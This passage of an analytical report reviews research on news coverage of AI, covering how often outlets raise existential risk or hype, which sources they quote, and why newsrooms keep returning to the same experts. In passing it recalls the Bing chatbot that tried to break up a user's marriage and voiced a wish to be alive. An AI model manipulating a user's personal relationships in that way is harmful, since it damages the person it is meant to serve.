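In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets raised existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, although much of the criticism of doom-laden coverage concerns the left-leaning New York Times. Among articles that reported harm, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental damage more often, in 2.4 percent of these articles compared with 0.7 percent on the right. Existential risk reached 23 percent among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but that figure means little because it is based on so few articles.

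In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 43 percent of articles in right-leaning outlets and 36 percent in left-leaning ones. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 26 percent on the right and 37 percent on the left. More surprisingly, discrimination and toxic content also appeared more often on the right, in 36 percent of articles compared with 25 percent on the left.

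Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets both worried about unfair AI, but they worried about unfairness to different groups, which a table of categories would not show. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that training on Wikipedia might bias ChatGPT against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software picked her out.

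The same happened with AI safety. Left-leaning outlets wrote about the "crude guardrails" that restrain ChatGPT, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that could annihilate humankind. Allaham and colleagues offer these as examples and did not count them, but they are consistent with the difference between 9.1 and 6.8 percent. The right-leaning group made up only about 6 percent of the American articles, and many of its articles came from sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, so it is a poor guide to the larger conservative outlets.

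### Hype and disappointment before ChatGPT

Hype is harder to count than mentions of extinction, because someone coding an article would have to know the evidence behind each claim. Researchers therefore usually count enthusiastic language, which measures only how excited an article sounds.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They classed a period as one of hype only if journalists were using the language of revolutions and breakthroughs and the amount of coverage was rising. Three graduate students read each article in full and recorded 40 features, including whether benefits or drawbacks got more emphasis.

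Of the 208 articles, 46 percent gave more weight to AI's benefits and 37 percent to its costs. But most contained no hype language, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. The New York Times, for example, described IBM's Watson system as a lesson in "technological hype and hubris". Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

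Where hype appeared, it usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product. The same article could also contain both hype and caution. Vicsek and colleagues take examples of both from a 2021 book review by Kevin Roose. The hype is about AI transforming "all realms of human experience", and the caution is that AI systems "can be clunky and erratic at times".

Benefits dominated 58 percent of the Wall Street Journal's articles, compared with 38 percent of the New York Times's and 29 percent of the Washington Post's. Yet the Journal used no more hype language than the other two, and it ran several articles attacking AI hype. Its reporters mostly wrote that existing products worked and made money. Such favourable coverage is hype only if the products don't work, so counting positive articles doesn't show how many were exaggerated.

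Tone varied greatly with who was quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, but in 12 percent of those that quoted no one with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, since reporters call the manufacturer about a launch and activists about a scandal. Reporters could also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, costs dominated in 38 percent of those in the New York Times and 7 percent of those in the Wall Street Journal.

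An earlier study was more critical of British newspapers, concluding that they encouraged readers to expect AI to solve almost any problem. The findings differ partly because the earlier study included only articles about the future. Vicsek and colleagues also included articles about the past and present, and 90 percent of their sample was mainly about the present. Forecasts attract grander language than reports on current software. In their sample too, articles that discussed the future were more favourable to AI than those that kept to the present.

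The biggest limit on the finding is the age of the articles. The study appeared in January 2026, but the articles run from July 2021 to June 2022, ending five months before the release of ChatGPT. The three papers were also publishing less about AI then than at their 2019 peak, and their coverage rose sharply only in 2023. Evidence of caution in 2021 therefore doesn't answer complaints about coverage in 2023 or 2026. Vicsek and colleagues write that later coverage seems to have amplified doomsday narratives, though they did not measure it.

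### What changed when ChatGPT arrived

Some of the alarm about AI predates ChatGPT. Several years before the chatbot appeared, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarises the study's findings as growing concern about losing control of AI, together with hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Fear and hope can rise together in one newspaper, and a single score for how positive its coverage is would hide both.

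For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They chose 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, rather than the newspapers that scholars usually study. The number of articles rose from 132 a month before the release to 842 a month after it.

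They then ran software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for example, it marks the warning, who gave it and what it was about. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after the launch. Warnings became three times as common relative to everything else.

Two people read 200 of these danger-related sentences from each half of the year to see what the dangers were. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them. In the rest, it was often neutral or was protecting people from something else. After the launch, it was the source in about two-thirds. Sentences about vague or very broad threats from AI rose from around 15 percent to nearly 30 percent. The others described more specific problems, such as fraud and abuse.

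The 45 percent found by Ryazanov and colleagues is much higher than the 7 percent figure, but it covers danger of every kind, including deepfakes and cheating in exams. The result also depends heavily on the unit of counting. Danger-related labels appeared in 45 percent of the later articles but made up only 2.2 percent of all the labels in those articles' sentences about AI. The later articles also mentioned AI more often, about 12 times each compared with 9 before, so each had more chances to include a word like "risk". That can't fully explain the increase, because danger also grew as a share of the labels, from 1.8 to 2.2 percent.

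Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, looked at the same twelve months and seem to have reached a different result. They built an index of "AI anxiety" and applied it to 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the launch, the index rose 61 percent in regional papers but fell 7 percent in national ones, including the New York Times and the Guardian.

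The index adds up nine features of a headline, including mentions of danger, verbs that treat AI as a person, words about the future, pronouns, simple wording and a lack of named people and places. A chatty headline that mentions no danger can therefore score higher than a formal one about a real threat. When Sanguinetti and Palomo used ordinary emotion-detection software instead, headlines across the whole sample became more negative after the launch, though positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

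The regional increase also came partly from a change in the mix of papers. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper with the lowest anxiety score of the ten, published 79 of the regional headlines before the launch, by far the largest share. Its output then doubled, while that of the Münchner Merkur in Munich grew nearly 38-fold. As La Voz's share shrank, the group's average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style. The scores of the four regional papers whose increases Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss did all rise, by between 16 and 59 percent, but each rose less than the group's 61 percent.

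Headlines can also misrepresent the articles beneath them. A researcher who coded only headlines would miss the "if" that qualified the Bing chatbot's wish to be alive, and the sceptics in the BBC's report on the extinction statement. Sanguinetti and Palomo chose headlines partly because they wanted to study where distortion was most likely.

Both collections end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement came out. They include coverage of that March's open letter and Hinton's departure from Google, but almost nothing about what followed the statement.

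### Drama without hype

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the three newspapers had not simply promoted AI. Their journalists kept returning to an idea that the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI is certain to change everything but nobody knows how. Such coverage can mislead readers about how much choice they have, even when it avoids both enthusiasm and doom.

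Magalhães and Smit propose the term "mediated technological drama" for this kind of coverage. In it, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI as if on a stage, and journalists become characters in the story they are telling. Roose's evening with the Bing chatbot fits this description well, since he was one of the two main characters. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, which was one way they expressed fears for human existence.

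This need not contradict the finding that existential risk appeared in 7 percent of articles reporting harm. A comparison can recur in three newspapers for three years without appearing in most of their articles, and the University of Manchester describes themes without giving percentages. A comparison with nuclear weapons may also be about arms races or treaties, which a coder looking for extinction would not count.

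Magalhães says the research "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook". He thinks they served the interests of the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. The first criticism is plausible, because readers who think nothing can stop a technology have little reason to try. But analysing newspapers alone cannot establish how coverage affects readers. Journalists may also have been describing the companies' power accurately, as Magalhães partly concedes. The finding may be out of date too, because in September 2026 Jacob Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban and Bernie Sanders's plan for a pause put the possibility of stopping AI in the news.

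### The months that none of these studies covers

The studies differ so much in what they examined that few of their results can really conflict.

| Study | Period | Outlets | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three leading US dailies | Full text of articles mainly about AI |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 to May 2023 | Ten national and regional papers | Headlines |
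| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | 18 popular free sites | Sentences that mention AI |
| Magalhães and Smit | June 2020 to September 2023 | One paper each in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | Recurring themes |
| Allaham and colleagues (both studies) | January 2022 to October 2024 | Mostly free English-language sites | Every harm mentioned in an article |

The press was probably disappointed with AI in 2021 and alarmed by 2023, but the studies that suggest this covered different outlets as well as different dates. Vicsek and colleagues studied only elite newspapers, while Ryazanov and colleagues left out the New York Times and the Washington Post because both charge for access. Some of the apparent growth in alarm could come from differences between papers like the Washington Post and the Daily Mail. The best evidence of a real change is the comparison Ryazanov and colleagues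 made within one set of sites, although some of those sites had hardly written about AI before ChatGPT.

Anthis and colleagues cover the longest recent period, with 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024. They used software to find clusters of related words and combined the results with interviews to map the ways people make sense of AI. One of the main debates they identify is over whether to speed up AI development or slow it down. They analysed only the text within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot", which came to about 84 words of the average 789-word article. This excludes irrelevant text from articles that mention AI only in passing, but it can also leave out a paragraph about AI's consequences that doesn't repeat the term.

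None of these studies includes anything published after October 2024, so they leave out the 2025 coverage of AGI, "AI 2027" and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as all coverage from September 2026. The 7 percent figure comes from earlier years, so it is not evidence against Bode's complaint about that month.

Even an enormous one-month surge in articles mentioning extinction could leave the yearly figure low. In another invented example, if newspapers published 1,000 AI articles every month, and 3 percent mentioned extinction in eleven months but 40 percent did in September, the share for the year would be about 6 percent. Someone who followed the news only in September would correctly remember that extinction came up often that month.

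The counts also leave out television, radio and podcasts. Hinton's appearance on *Newsnight*, Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon's appearance with Jon Stewart would be missing from them unless a website wrote about them. A count of the 2026 coverage would need to include transcripts as well as articles, give monthly figures, and separate items that are mainly about extinction from those that only mention it.

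## Who gets quoted about AI, and who is left out?

In most counts by researchers, people from companies supply more of the quotations and opinions in AI news than people from universities, and far more than people from campaign groups. It is much less certain whether people who warn of extinction also get more than their share, because researchers have usually sorted sources by employer, which doesn't show whether a source expects AI to cause human extinction.

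### Company voices

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, an often-cited 2018 study published by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry announcements, initiatives and new products, including running shoes and sex robots, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

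A third of the sources came from industry, and most of those were chief executives or other senior managers. Universities supplied 17 percent and government roughly 5 to 6 percent. About one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

Industry sources made up a third of those quoted, the largest share but not a majority. A company's staff are the obvious people to ask about its new phone, so the choice of stories explains part of the choice of sources. The more damaging finding is that journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problems companies said it would solve, from cancer to coffee delivery.

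Industry's share was twice as high in a later count of the New York Times. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) describes a study by the New Protagonist Network, a group that examines the technology industry's influence on reporting. Of the people quoted in a sample of the Times's AI articles from January to March 2024, 67 percent worked in commercial technology. Officials, professors, campaigners and others made up the rest. Among all the people the Times mentioned, quoted or not, 61 percent worked in the industry and 3.5 percent for civil society organisations. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and a few big company stories could have shifted the result over such a short period.

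Barakat also noticed that the Times called sources from companies "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Another article reported that "civil society groups and academics" were worried about regulation, without naming any. One of her other examples is weaker. She objects that an article about X's lawsuit against an anti-hate research group moved on to Musk's other lawsuits, but Musk owns X, and readers might reasonably want to know how often he sues.

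The largest count covers 37,954 articles from eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States between 2018 and 2024. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, used a language model to list the organisations in each article. Companies appeared in 93.5 percent of the New York Times's articles, academic institutions in 59.6 percent, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in 35.8 percent and trade unions in 4.4 percent. The Guardian mentioned unions most often, in nearly 10 percent of its articles. These figures count mentions, not quotations, so an article that only names Google counts as much as one that interviews its chief executive.

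The model also labelled each mention positive, neutral or negative. In all eight papers, the balance was less favourable for business than for universities or NGOs. It was slightly negative for business in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Guardian, even though they wrote about companies very often. This is compatible with Vicsek's finding that articles quoting only people with a stake in a product are more positive, because a reporter can mention a company mainly to criticise it.

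### The journalist's own voice

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied who interprets AI for newspaper readers. Coders recorded every interpretation of AI, and who put it forward, in 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022. The articles came from a quality paper and a tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent.

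With journalists excluded, business people supplied about 36 percent of the interpretations and scientists about 31 percent. That lead is much narrower than in the British study, where industry led universities two to one. Zai and colleagues had expected business people to dominate but concluded that the evidence didn't support this.

Another method used software to pick out people and organisations acting as the subject of a sentence, and politicians came first, with 32.8 percent. But a sentence can describe what a minister did without giving the minister's opinion, and the software missed most of the journalists because they seldom name themselves.

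| Count | What the researchers counted | Companies | Universities and scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen, six British outlets | Sources | 33% | 17% |
| Barakat, New York Times | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |
| Zai and colleagues, eight papers in four countries | Interpretations of AI, including the journalist's | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| García-García and colleagues, New York Times | Articles that mention at least one such organisation | 93.5% | 59.6% |

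Companies are the most quoted source in every row, though by varying margins. But source counts leave out the person who writes the article. In Kevin Roose's column about the Bing chatbot, the only outside expert he quoted was a Microsoft executive, so a source count would include the executive but miss the warning, which came from Roose himself.

A few reporters also write much of the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 3,098 articles published by four British and American outlets over 11 years. Cade Metz, who later interviewed Geoffrey Hinton for the Times, wrote more than 200 of them.

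### People whom nobody interviews

*Media representation of AI in Italy* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026) analysed 563 articles in the print editions of four Italian newspapers from May to August 2024, when the European Union was completing its AI Act. The study found that big technology companies dominated the coverage, which included no one from civil society with more radical opinions and no one harmed by an AI system. Journalists often called for "rules" on AI without describing the ones Europe was adopting.

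García-García and colleagues found NGOs in about 24 percent of AI articles in Corriere della Sera and La Repubblica, two of the papers in the Italian study. They covered seven years rather than three and a half months, and an article can mention an NGO without quoting anyone from it. The Hermes Center, which published the Italian study, is itself a digital rights group, the kind of organisation the study found missing, so it has an interest in the result. But García-García and colleagues also found companies far ahead of NGOs, in more than 85 percent of the AI articles in each paper.

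Reporters have less excuse for leaving out people whom AI has harmed than for quoting so few campaigners. A reporter covering hiring software can find a rejected applicant without knowing anything about neural networks. In the four-country study, too, ordinary citizens supplied only a small share of the interpretations.

### Which professors get the call

Quoting more academics would not necessarily make the coverage more independent. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues searched 114 major news outlets for articles mentioning any of the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain or the 150 most cited in the United States. The search covered 1980 to September 2019.

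The ten scholars mentioned most often in the news received 76.9 percent of all the mentions in Britain and 70 percent in the United States. The ten whom other researchers cited most received 7.5 percent in Britain and 3.6 percent in the United States. Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between how often academics cited a scholar and how often newspapers mentioned them. Ryazanov and colleagues mistakenly report that the ten most cited scholars took 70 percent of the media space.

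The 70 percent figure is a little less striking than it sounds, because the ten most-mentioned people in any ranking will have a disproportionate share of the mentions. Citations also do not measure how useful a scholar is to a reporter, since someone famous among colleagues for one technique may have little to say about whether AI will take people's jobs.

The clearest pattern was that scholars with ties to industry had a much larger share of news mentions than of academic citations. In the United States, the 29 of 150 scholars who were affiliated with a company had 19.3 percent of the citations and 71.9 percent of the mentions. In Britain, 20 such scholars had 15 percent of the citations and 56.6 percent of the mentions. The split between industry and universities in the 2018 study probably understates industry's presence, since some of the professors also worked for companies.

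Brennen and colleagues' model suggests that a scholar with industry ties gets about 35 times as many mentions as one without them in Britain, and 21 times as many in the United States, but the estimates are so uncertain that only the direction is worth remembering. The link doesn't show that a company job makes a scholar famous. Companies also hire scholars who are already famous, and one British journalist told the researchers that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind".

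### "The one who is actually making it"

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge's project, Shaping AI, analysed Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who had covered AI. Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and social scientists were "conspicuous in their absence". *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) also quotes a Canadian journalist who defended using AI developers as sources by asking who could be better placed to talk about AI "than the one who is actually making it".

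The journalist was right that only people who have trained a very large model know at first hand how the training went, but that doesn't explain the coverage before 2019. Reporters who wanted to quote someone who made AI had plenty of people to choose from. Of the 300 leading scholars whom Brennen and colleagues studied, 176 had no news mentions, and those 176 accounted for more than half of the group's citations.

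The argument is stronger now that a few companies build the most capable models. Even so, the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing development far outnumber the dozen or so people whose names recur in the news.

In the 2018 study, most of the industry sources British reporters quoted were senior executives, not the engineers who make the technology. An executive's job is to run the company and raise its value. Some executives, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, understand the technology very well, but the justification for quoting engineers doesn't automatically apply to their employers.

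The biggest weakness is that reporters chose people for their technical knowledge, then asked for and printed their views on the economy and the future of humanity, where having built an AI system is much less of a qualification. Dandurand and colleagues found that the AI experts in Canadian papers rarely discussed the technical side of their research. One journalist explained that "there's only room for so much depth about technical issues".

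In research published on 20 April 2023, Dandurand and colleagues described Hinton and Bengio as advocates for AI with a vested interest in its success. Bengio had already signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and 11 days after publication the Times reported that Hinton had left Google and was warning of disaster. Reporters could therefore keep interviewing the same two men and get a very different message, a change that counting names alone would miss.

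### Famous people outside their field

Critics of people who warn of extinction first questioned their expertise. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) examined public warnings made between 2014 and 2018 by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because their authority has spread from fields they undeniably know to AI, where their knowledge is questionable. In a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk and argued that Nick Bostrom's book rests on "suspicious data in terms of expertise".

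As evidence, Galanos set out the warnings in the order the press carried them, then traced their influence in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI specialists were largely missing from the debate. For a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They thought hype could damage their research by leading people to hope for or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted making slightly exaggerated promises to win funding, so quoting specialists instead of celebrities would not get rid of hype.

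A famous non-specialist could get the attention even when an expert was available to make the same argument. On 1 May 2014 the Independent published an article saying that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be our worst mistake in history. The University of Nottingham lists the physicist Stephen Hawking as a co-author, along with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. John Oliver quoted from the article when he interviewed Hawking the next month, but Russell did not appear.

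Since 2023, the best-known figures warning about AI risk have included Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. Philip Ball has questioned whether the people who build a technology understand its dangers best. That doubt applies to Hinton and Bengio, and equally to Yann LeCun when he says that extinction won't happen.

A chronology can show that famous people gave warnings and that officials took notice, but not what share of the coverage those people received or whether officials would have acted differently without them.

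### Do people who warn of extinction dominate?

The few relevant figures from before ChatGPT suggest that critics of AI were mentioned less often than people developing it. In the Canadian newspapers studied, Stephen Hawking was the most-cited critic, with 71 mentions, while Yoshua Bengio had nearly 500. Elon Musk appeared more often than Bengio, but he is hard to classify because he both sold AI and warned about it.

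Zai and colleagues recorded when speakers described AI in sweeping terms, either as a marvel that would bring in a new age or as a menace that might overrule or even wipe out humans. Politicians and business people were proportionately the most euphoric. Those who leaned towards apocalypse were mainly campaigners, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science. The prominence of business people in those two years therefore mostly brought enthusiasm. The sample ends less than two weeks before ChatGPT's release.

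There is little evidence for the period since then. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage became more centred on experts and political leaders after the chatbot's launch, but these "experts" could be Hinton or his opponents. Carrer and Chiusi found that the Italian papers often discussed risks in existential or philosophical terms, as things that might happen one day, but illustrated benefits with real products. Their category of existential or philosophical risks includes worries about human creativity and autonomy, so it is much broader than extinction.

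Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, set out to identify the main voices in British coverage of AI and extinction because earlier research had looked at media coverage of AI only in general. She closely read selected articles, a method that is good for showing how a reporter builds up a speaker's authority but can't measure how often this happens.

Sorting people by employer could even give the wrong answer about balance. The Center for AI Safety and Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project are both non-profits, so a coder would probably put them in the same category as AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability now. A newspaper that doubled its civil society sources would then look more balanced in the table, even if every source it added expected a catastrophe.

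Nielsen, who worked on both of the Reuters Institute's counts, contrasts the complaint about an "AI panic" with research showing that coverage is generally positive and led by industry. That describes the research fairly, but much of it predates the coverage that critics object to. Torres's complaint that major outlets keep featuring members of one intellectual movement remains largely untested. The four early reports on Coxon's resignation quoted no named sceptic, which makes the complaint plausible for September 2026 and justifies a proper count, but four reports are too few to confirm it.

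### Twelve men

On 3 December 2023 the New York Times published a list called "Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement". It named twelve people, none of them women, as VentureBeat's *Fei-Fei Li and the binders full of women in AI* pointed out the next day. The twelve were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Reid Hoffman, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella, Larry Page, Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg.

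The most obvious omission from the New York Times list was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition possible. Li shared a post by the journalist Kara Swisher objecting to the list, and a petition, *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List*, followed. The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys' club* connected the list to a long history of leaving women out of accounts of science. The Times left Li out of its history of the field even though the Economist, NPR and Wired had all just interviewed her about her memoir.

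Besides its gender balance, the list is odd for including Hinton but not Bengio and LeCun, the other two "godfathers" of AI. Ten of the twelve were founders, executives or investors. At least six had publicly warned of catastrophe: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Musk and Yudkowsky. Nobody on the list was known mainly for studying present-day harms. Critics who think industry dominates AI coverage and critics who think doom dominates it can both cite this list, because many of the people on it are industry figures who have warned of catastrophe.

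It also weakens the defence that reporters name people who build AI. Yudkowsky is a writer and Thiel is an investor, while Li had built one of the things the AI boom depended on.

Brennen and colleagues found only 18 women among their 300 leading scholars, and those women received 6.7 percent of the news mentions, close to their 6 percent share of the group. But eight women had 11.4 percent of the mentions in the United States, while ten had 1.4 percent in Britain. Overall, journalists seem to have reproduced an existing imbalance among top computer scientists, and in Britain they made it worse.

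Brennen and colleagues note that women lead many of the major research groups on AI's social effects. A reporter who looks for experts only among highly cited computer scientists will find few women and will miss most of the people who study how AI affects workers, patients and suspects.

### Whose warnings?

In 2023 some critics complained that the press had treated Hinton's warning as a revelation after paying less attention to women who had been warning about AI for years. They usually named Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

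Dandurand and colleagues make a related argument, that coverage of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause "overshadowed real and well-documented harms", such as racism, sexism and the exploitation of workers. The work they link to includes Buolamwini's research on bias and a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They give no counts showing that one kind of coverage displaced the other.

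None of these studies compares how often newspapers quoted the three women with how often they quoted Hinton. There is better evidence about coverage of the women's subject. Allaham and colleagues found discrimination in more articles than existential risk, so reporters did cover the kind of harm that Gebru and Buolamwini had described, though they may not have quoted either of them.

Hinton, a pioneer who had come to fear his own work, obviously appealed to editors, but Gebru's was in some ways the better story. She lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of her employer's technology, while Hinton insisted that he had not left Google to criticise it. If newspapers gave her departure less attention, it was not obviously because it was less newsworthy.

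Researchers could compare how the same newspapers covered Gebru's and Hinton's departures from Google in the month after each, and check whether the articles explained the warning or only reported the quarrel. They would have to allow for timing, because the number of articles about AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Gebru left two years before that increase and Hinton five months after it began, so Hinton would probably have had a far larger audience even if editors had thought the two warnings equally important.

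## Why do newsrooms return to the same people and the same story?

Editors have good reasons to keep interviewing Geoffrey Hinton, most of which don't depend on whether he is right. Readers recognise his name, and a rival may interview him first. Journalists and their critics also blame deadlines, access to companies, publicity campaigns and, increasingly, funding for the repetition. There is fairly good evidence that busy reporters rely on familiar people and on stories others have prepared. The evidence that readers want stories about catastrophe is mostly anecdotal, and nobody appears to have shown that funding changed what an established newsroom published.

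### Do readers prefer catastrophe?

Freethink collected three claims from 2023 about how widely AI stories were read. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Kevin Roose's column about the Bing chatbot "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". Ian Hogarth said his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. Steve Rose of the Guardian tweeted that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had so far drawn five times as many readers as one on the best-case scenarios, though the tweet no longer exists.

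Only Rose's figure is a comparison, but the worst-case article's headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second", and would probably have drawn more readers than most headlines on any subject. The two articles may also have had different positions on the home page. Scott was talking about another company's readership, and many of those readers may have come to read about the chatbot that tried to break up a marriage.

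Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker told Freethink that people pay more attention to negative things than to positive ones. That is a good reason to expect bad news about AI, but it doesn't explain why the news would be about extinction. Fraud, deepfakes and wrongful arrests are also negative, and such harms got more coverage than extinction in the years researchers have counted. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, gave a reason for negative coverage unrelated to clicks, which is that congratulating a company doesn't hold anyone to account.

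Many news sites show different headlines to random groups of readers and keep the one that more people click. Their records could show how much the word "extinction" adds to a warning's audience. If published, those figures would be much stronger evidence than a deleted tweet.

### Deadlines and the reporter's inbox

Gorey (2019), in *Should we believe the hype?*, described an inbox full of offers from companies to comment on Amazon's latest speaker or on a program that had won a board game. He suspected that many journalists knew too little about AI to go much deeper, which made a product easier to write about than an algorithm for finding antibiotics. Scientists were harder to get, and Scott Brennen, who worked on the British source count, told him that some researchers worried about talking to reporters because other reporters had misquoted them.

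Dandurand and colleagues found that Canadian technology reporters interviewed the same computer scientists "over and over again". In 2023, Paris Martineau of The Information blamed the state of the business, telling CJR that newsrooms had lost advertising and staff, needed traffic from search engines and felt they had to cover every angle of a popular subject, including the sensational ones. Reporters know how their newsrooms work, but they have a reason to blame their employers' budgets rather than their own judgement.

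Other outlets then republish the first reporter's story through syndication. The BBC's article on Hinton's departure from Google also ran in New Zealand, and the Associated Press's reports on Jacob Coxon appeared on MPR News and in Fortune. A reader who sees the same man in four outlets may assume that four editors independently chose him, when three of them only bought or copied the story.

Hiring more specialists would help with the shallow reporting, but not necessarily with the repetition. Specialists such as Roose and Cade Metz are valuable partly because they have sources who will talk to them, and they may keep returning to those sources.

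### What companies can offer and withhold

An AI company decides when to release a model, which reporters see it early and which of them may question the chief executive. Reporters often accept an embargo, which gives them time to read the technical documents before they write. The embargo also makes the first articles appear together, usually before outsiders could test the product.

Subramaniam Vincent, a media ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told CJR that reporters tend to follow the companies' own predictions for their products. Executives reinforce this by posting their own announcements on social media. At a briefing about a new model, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, a company slogan that all of them could then quote.

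Broadcasters advertise their access to technology leaders. When NPR (2026) announced *Machine Gods*, a podcast by Roose and his colleague Casey Newton, it promised "access to the leaders actively shaping the future of technology". A programme that sells itself this way needs those leaders to keep appearing on it. However, the podcast's second episode featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026).

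Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies punish critical reporters by refusing interviews, because refusals are seldom reported. The clearest case of a company blocking an interview is Jon Stewart's account of Apple and Lina Khan, but Apple was his employer, not his source. Reporters' need for access to companies helps explain why so many executives appear in the coverage. It doesn't explain why Yudkowsky and Coxon appear too, since Yudkowsky has no product to demonstrate and Anthropic presumably didn't arrange Coxon's interviews.

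### Stories that arrive ready to print

People who warn about AI have been good at producing news. The Center for AI Safety's statement was short enough to quote in full, and reporters could call its famous signatories. "AI 2027" had a year in its title. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a book tour, and Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an interview before he posted his thread. Editors could schedule coverage of each of these, but unfair rejections by hiring software happen every day and give editors no launch date to plan around.

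Some of this repetition results from deliberate outreach to reporters. *Why talk to journalists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges people who work on AI safety to get to know reporters before they need them. "It's pretty easy to steer articles," it says, and one quotation is often enough to connect an article about AI to existential risk. The post warns that if safety researchers stay silent, reporters will hear from company publicists instead.

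That is advice rather than a measurement, and someone trying to persuade shy researchers to talk to the press has a reason to make it sound easy. But it fits Allaham and colleagues' finding that articles mentioning extinction usually covered several other worries too. Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork told Gorey that scientists, governments and companies all dress up their stories to attract journalists, who then emphasise things slightly differently, and that the exaggeration grows at each stage.

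Most charities plan publicity, and there is nothing disreputable about it. The biggest waves of coverage described so far, in May 2023 and September 2026, began with prepared events, but nobody has measured how many articles about extinction began that way.

### The money behind AI reporters

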